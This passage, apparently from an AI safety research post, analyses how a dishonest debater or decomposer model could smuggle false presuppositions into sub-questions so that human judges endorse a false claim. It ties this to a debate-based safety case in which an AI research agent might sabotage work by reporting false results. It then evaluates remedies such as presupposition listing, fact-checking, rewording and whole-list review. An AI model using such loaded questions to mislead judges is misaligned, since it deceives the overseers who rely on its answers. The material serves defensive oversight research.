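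Paying for better answers should work in the bridge example, where a team with a day to work on the question would surely count the cables. But the team has to study the right questions. Suppose that one normal question in a thousand has a false presupposition and that judges accept 60% of these presuppositions. This adds only 0.06 percentage points to their error rate on normal questions. If a decomposer puts a false presupposition into every question it asks, the error rate on its questions is 60%. A study of normal questions would therefore miss the problem almost completely. The post points out that developers can always find out what trained debaters ask by running them, so experts could examine a sample of those questions instead.

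Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thinks a single error rate is too crude. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. Presupposition smuggling fits this description well, because the judges' mistakes about the bridge all support the same false claim and so don't cancel out.

It is therefore reasonable to call accommodation a human error, but this doesn't restore the guarantee, because the error bounds that mathematicians know how to use only limit how common errors are. A shared presupposition can lead to a wrong result with only forty errors in a million, if the result depends on those forty.

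### Where this leaves the safety case

The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* shows how such proofs might be used in practice. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The one sketched here is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by reporting false results. The company uses debate to train the agent to be honest. The case has four main claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it honest in all but a small share of cases, it stays that honest while in use, and the company can tolerate the remaining mistakes.

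The sketch lists three key assumptions. Training must explore enough strategies that the agent can't hold back its best play, the protocol must avoid obfuscated arguments, and there must be "good human input", meaning that human judges, or models imitating them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them. This last assumption is stricter than a limit on errors on normal questions, because it covers whatever questions the debaters learn to ask.

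If accommodation is a human error, presupposition smuggling directly violates this assumption. To make the assumption more plausible, the sketch restricts the agent to questions about AI research, where people are expected to have less systematic bias, and excludes questions that involve value judgments. These restrictions probably do little against false presuppositions, because purely technical questions can contain them too. For example, "Did the improvement hold in all the repeated runs?" presupposes that somebody repeated the run.

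If the judges read the questions loosely, though, their answers are correct and the assumption about human input seems to hold. The sketch could still fail, because nobody checked whether those answers settle the original claim. The simplest repair is to broaden "good human input" to include reliable judgment of decompositions. This assumption would be much more demanding, and evidence that judges answer narrow questions well would no longer be enough to support it.

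The sketch includes safeguards beyond the initial training. The company keeps debating the agent's answers while the agent is in use, and retrains it on the results. It also confines the agent to an isolated data centre and resets it regularly, so that a few mistakes can't do much harm. These measures would limit the damage from an occasional false assumption that slips past the judges, but they would not correct a habit of asking loaded questions, because retraining uses the same judges. If the judges accept a loaded question during training, they will probably accept it again afterwards, and the agent will be rewarded again for asking it.

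## Checking the questions for hidden assumptions

Developers can change how judges see and answer a decomposer's questions. They can allow an answer besides yes and no, list what each question assumes, have someone else reword the questions, or show some judges the whole list. None of these changes requires an opponent, so they could also protect schemes that use a single model. Researchers have tried several of them on ordinary questions, but apparently never on questions from a model that was trying to mislead a judge.

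### A third answer

The simplest change is to let a judge answer, "This question assumes something false or unproven." A judge asked about cable 3 can then object to the assumption that the inspection was complete without implying anything about the tension. She can object if she finds no record of a complete inspection, even if she doesn't know that the inspectors skipped four cables.

She should also have to name the assumption. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) describes showing five people different replies to 100 questions with unverifiable presuppositions. The raters preferred replies that named the presupposition to ones that just called the question unanswerable. In a debate, naming the assumption also lets somebody else check whether the objection is right.

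This option works only if judges notice the fault, and an instruction to look for faults can make them object to almost everything. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested two small models on 120 Reddit questions with false presuppositions and 120 sound ones. The models first answered normally. In a second test, they were told to point out any false assumption instead of answering. In a third, they received that instruction only for the 35% of questions that a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, rated most likely to contain a false assumption.

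| When the model received the instruction | Llama-3.1-8B: faulty / sound questions challenged | Qwen2.5-7B: faulty / sound questions challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Every time | 74% / 57% | 76% / 78% |
| When the probe was suspicious | 42% / 14% | 41% / 16% |

When every question came with the instruction, Qwen challenged sound questions about as often as faulty ones, so its objections were not evidence that a question was faulty. The probe made the objections much more selective, which suggests that the models' internal activity contained information that their answers didn't reflect. But a 14% rate of false challenges is still high. If judges objected independently at that rate, eight checks of a sound argument would produce at least one false objection about 70% of the time.

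The models also often gave the wrong reason. When they received the instruction every time, an automated comparison confirmed that Llama correctly challenged only 47% of the faulty questions and Qwen 61%. The comparison missed some good corrections, but other corrections were confidently wrong. People and larger models may do better, as the students who could answer "can't say" did on sound questions. Even so, an objection should lead the judge to check the assumption rather than automatically reject the argument.

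### Listing what each question assumes

A scheme can also require a list of every question's presuppositions and accept a decomposition only if another sub-question establishes each presupposition. A question should rely only on answers to earlier questions, because otherwise two questions could each assume what the other is supposed to establish.

In the bridge case, the decomposer has to add "Did the inspectors examine all twelve cables?" before the argument can go ahead. A judge answers this question first, and the answer is no. Nobody has to suspect that the assumption is false, because leaving out the question already counts as a fault under this rule.

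The rule depends on finding the presuppositions. Kim and colleagues wrote a program that looked for grammatical triggers in a question and filled in a template. It produced 162 presuppositions from 53 questions, and 134 (83%) were correct. Most of the others were ungrammatical, and a few were silly, such as the claim that "Bachelor's degree" presupposes a bachelor who has a degree.

Later systems use language models instead. In *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions*, Wang and Blanco (2025) had GPT-4o list the assumptions behind questions from three datasets. It found an average of 4.7 per question, and nearly all were assumptions the questions actually made. But Wang and Blanco couldn't measure how many it had missed, because nobody knows what a complete list would contain.

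That missing figure matters most for debate, because the false conclusion could depend on an assumption that the list omits, while an unnecessary entry only wastes some of a judge's time.

Many false assumptions also have no obvious trigger. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2023) sorted 50 false presuppositions from Reddit questions. Only 6% were about whether something existed, which is the kind the bridge decomposer uses. Another 22% were about how facts were related, which were often only implicit. The two people who first labelled each question agreed only 75% of the time on whether it contained a false presupposition, partly because they differed on what the writer had assumed.

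*Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025) reports similar variation among practitioners, who can write down different assumptions for the same target depending on their discipline and organisation. The scheme could use this variation by having several people with different backgrounds each list the assumptions they find, and requiring a question for every assumption on any list. A decomposer rewarded in training for passing the check could then hide an assumption only if everyone missed it, but the combined list would take longer to check.

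### Checking whether the assumptions are true

If the list is long, developers will want a model to check it before a judge sees it. Kim and colleagues tried this in 2021 by comparing each presupposition with a Wikipedia page. Their best system was right 79% of the time, compared with 78% for always guessing the more common answer. Two years later, Yu and colleagues found that models could identify presuppositions moderately well but struggled to tell whether they were true, largely because they didn't find the right evidence.

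*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* shows that this weakness can make a question-answering system worse overall. The researchers compared ordinary answering with methods for catching false presuppositions. These included warnings in the prompt, extra training, and pipelines that extract each presupposition and fact-check it. They tested Gemini 3 Flash and several small open models on four sets of questions:

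- Google searches;
- Reddit posts;
- questions about cancer that physicians had verified;
- artificial questions made by altering facts in a database, such as one about the year in which Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe.

Each set also contained sound questions, and methods that caught more false presuppositions generally did worse on the sound ones. For example, when Gemini answered the cancer questions directly and without documents, it fully corrected 29% of the false presuppositions and answered every sound question normally. When it first had to decide whether a question contained a false assumption, it fully corrected 92% of the false presuppositions but rejected 94% of the sound questions.

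The researchers also labelled 100 questions that people had asked a chatbot, and found false presuppositions in about 13%. They scored responses from 1 to 5 and weighted the scores accordingly:

0.13 × (score on faulty questions) + 0.87 × (score on sound questions)

In the cancer example, this gives about 4.6 for answering directly and 1.7 with the extra step. By this measure, answering directly was the best method in the study, and asking the model to identify false assumptions first was the worst on all four sets.

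This ranking doesn't carry over to debate, because the 13% rate is for people who aren't trying to deceive. A dishonest decomposer could put a false presupposition into every question. With the cancer scores, the extra step becomes worthwhile once more than about 60% of questions are faulty. Accepting an unsafe bridge is also much worse than correcting someone unnecessarily.

The researchers' separate test of fact-checking is more relevant. They gave the checkers accurate lists of presuppositions, so extraction mistakes could not affect the results. MiniCheck, in the table, is a model built for fact-checking.

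| Checker and evidence | Questions | False presuppositions rejected | True presuppositions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | Altered facts | 94% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | Cancer | 96% | 31% |
| MiniCheck, all documents | Altered facts | 97% | 46% |
| Llama-3-8B, four passages | Altered facts | 95% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all documents | Cancer | 100% | 7% |

The weaker checkers caught nearly every false presupposition because they rejected most presuppositions, including those they couldn't prove. Extra reasoning didn't fix this. On the altered facts, with four passages to read, Gemini accepted 68% of the true presuppositions without reasoning and 53% with it.

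When judging whether a bridge is safe, it is partly right to reject whatever the evidence doesn't support, because a safety argument should fail if nobody can show that the inspectors examined every cable. But a checker that can't find the right page of the inspection log would also reject an honest argument that the log supports.

### Six false alarms

Suppose that an honest decomposer also writes forty questions, each with three assumptions of its own, and that all 120 assumptions are true. A checker that wrongly flags only 5% of true assumptions will produce

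120 × 0.05 = 6

false alarms on average. If a single flag were enough to reject an argument, and the errors were independent, only about 0.2% of such honest lists would pass. At the best rate in the table, where Gemini wrongly rejected 24% of true presuppositions, there would be about 28 false alarms. At its 69% rate on the cancer questions, there would be about 83.

Now suppose that a dishonest decomposer's forty questions contain the same 120 true assumptions and also a false one, that the inspection was complete. Even if the checker catches the false assumption, it raises seven flags, six of them mistaken. The decomposer can't be the one to decide which flags are correct, because it could explain away all seven with equal confidence. A dishonest opponent could insist that all seven were fatal. Running the same checker again would probably repeat its errors.

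The judge therefore has to resolve the flags. Each one is rewritten as a direct question and given to her with the relevant record. Seven questions are manageable, and to answer one of them she has to count the cables in the log.

A longer list makes this harder. Four hundred questions of the same kind would produce about 60 false alarms along with the one real flag. A judge with time to examine only seven of those 61 flags, chosen at random, would have about an 11% chance of examining the real one. A judge with more time might stop taking flags seriously after dismissing dozens of them.

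Developers can limit the length of the list, merge flags about the same assumption, and then have the judge start with the assumption that the most questions share. In the bridge case, the judge would first check whether the inspection was complete, because all forty questions assume it was. An opponent who knows the facts could also choose which flag the judge examines first, with a limit on her challenges so that she can't bury an honest argument in objections.

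The judge could also skip the automatic checker and examine a random sample of the assumptions herself. It matters how she draws them. If she picks eight of the 121 different assumptions, she has only about a 7% chance of including the complete inspection. If she instead picks eight of the forty questions, and then one of the four assumptions behind each, the chance is

1 − (3/4)^8 ≈ 90%

The second method works better because a shared assumption is behind every question she could pick.

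### Rewording the questions

Someone with no stake in the argument could rewrite each question to remove any assumption that earlier answers haven't established. In the bridge example, the rewriter would change the opening words to "In the inspection that the log records", so that the forty answers no longer seem to cover every cable. The rewriter has to recognise the assumption but not find out whether it is true, so this method avoids the problem of weak fact-checking.

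Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, tested a similar method in which a language model rewrote the questions. One of their examples is the claim that a Bollywood film won an Oscar in 1928, a year before the first Oscars. An ordinary decomposition might include the question of which Bollywood film won. In the reworded version, the first question is whether there was an Oscar that year, the second is whether a Bollywood film won it, and the third is which film it was. A reasoning model used the questions and evidence to decide whether the claim was supported.

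The table shows its accuracy with three different prompts, averaged so that supported and unsupported claims count equally.

| Claims | Prompt | No sub-questions | Ordinary sub-questions | Reworded sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | A | 73.7% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Biomedical | B | 72.3% | 76.7% | 77.7% |
| Biomedical | C | 77.6% | 78.0% | 78.3% |
| Wikipedia | A | 76.4% | 79.3% | 79.0% |
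| Wikipedia | B | 73.4% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| Wikipedia | C | 80.7% | 81.7% | 82.3% |

Most of the improvement came from having sub-questions at all. Rewording them added at most one percentage point here, and it lowered accuracy with two of the three prompts on the Wikipedia claims. This is only weak evidence against rewording in debate, because the model's original questions weren't written to mislead and may have contained few harmful assumptions. Roy Dipta and Ferraro also didn't check by hand whether the reworded questions still contained presuppositions.

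A human rewriter could have no stake in the outcome, but that is harder to guarantee for a model. If the rewriter is a copy of the decomposer, it may miss the same assumptions or even cooperate with the decomposer.

### Reading the whole list

Rewording alone isn't enough to reject the bridge argument, because somebody still has to notice that forty readings from eight cables don't show that all twelve are safe. A second group of judges could therefore read the claim and all the questions and answers, then decide whether the answers, if correct, would settle the claim.

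This works better after rewording, because the judge and the reviewer are then less likely to read the same question differently. Reviewers could also write down what the claim requires before they see the list, so that the decomposer's choice of questions doesn't shape their expectations. For the bridge, they would probably write that there are twelve cables and that each needs an inspection.

Reviewers should expect gaps in honest lists too. Roy Dipta and Ferraro had a model compare their questions with the Wikipedia dataset's breakdown of each claim. It judged that the questions covered about 89% of the parts. An omission is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, but the argument still shouldn't pass until someone fills the gap.

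Ought's judges missed gaps even in short arguments, and nobody can carefully read a list of forty thousand questions. A program could at least count the different cables in the list, but it would need separate instructions for each kind of claim.

### Where the checking can stop

One objection is that the checking questions have presuppositions too. If every question had 4.7 new assumptions, and each of these became a question with 4.7 of its own, the third round alone would add about 104 assumptions for each original question, or more than 4,000 for forty questions. Many would be repeats, but the process has no natural end. Wang and Blanco wondered whether a list of assumptions for a question about ice cubes should include the fact that water can freeze in the shape of a cube.

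The usual reply is that checking only needs to reach something the judge can verify directly, such as the number of entries in the log or cables on the bridge.

This is a good reply if the judge checks the assumptions. If she may stop whenever an assumption seems too obvious to check, she could accept that the inspection was complete because it seems obvious. A better rule would let her stop only when she reaches a record or an observation. She could then use the log to confirm which cables the inspectors examined, but not whether they measured a representative spot on each one.

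### When the false assumptions are scattered

That limitation is serious in the version of the bridge case where two of 300 assumptions are false and each hides an unsafe cable. The remedies do much less here than they do against one shared assumption:

| Remedy | One false assumption shared by forty questions | Two false assumptions among 300 |
|---|---|---|
| A third answer | Helps if any judge asks for proof of the complete inspection | Helps little, because only two questions are affected and nothing in them looks wrong |
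| Requiring a question for every assumption | Adds one question that a judge can always answer from the log | Adds up to 300 questions, many of which the log can't answer |
| Sampling the assumptions behind eight questions | About a 90% chance of reaching it | About a 5% chance of reaching either one |
| Rewording | Removes the false suggestion that the readings cover every cable | Can make the assumptions visible, but the readings still depend on them |
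| Reading the whole list | Can reveal that four cables are missing | Reveals how much the argument takes for granted, but not which parts are false |

A fact-checking model that caught both false assumptions and wrongly flagged 5% of the true ones would leave the judge about 17 flags to examine instead of 300 assumptions. To be that accurate, the model would need evidence that the debaters don't have, such as the inspectors' photographs. With only the log, a model that rejects whatever it can't prove would flag a large share of the assumptions, both in this argument and in an honest argument about a safe bridge.

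New measurements would help more than further work on the questions. If inspectors accurately measured four of the twelve cables, chosen at random, they would have about a 58% chance of finding at least one of the two unsafe ones.
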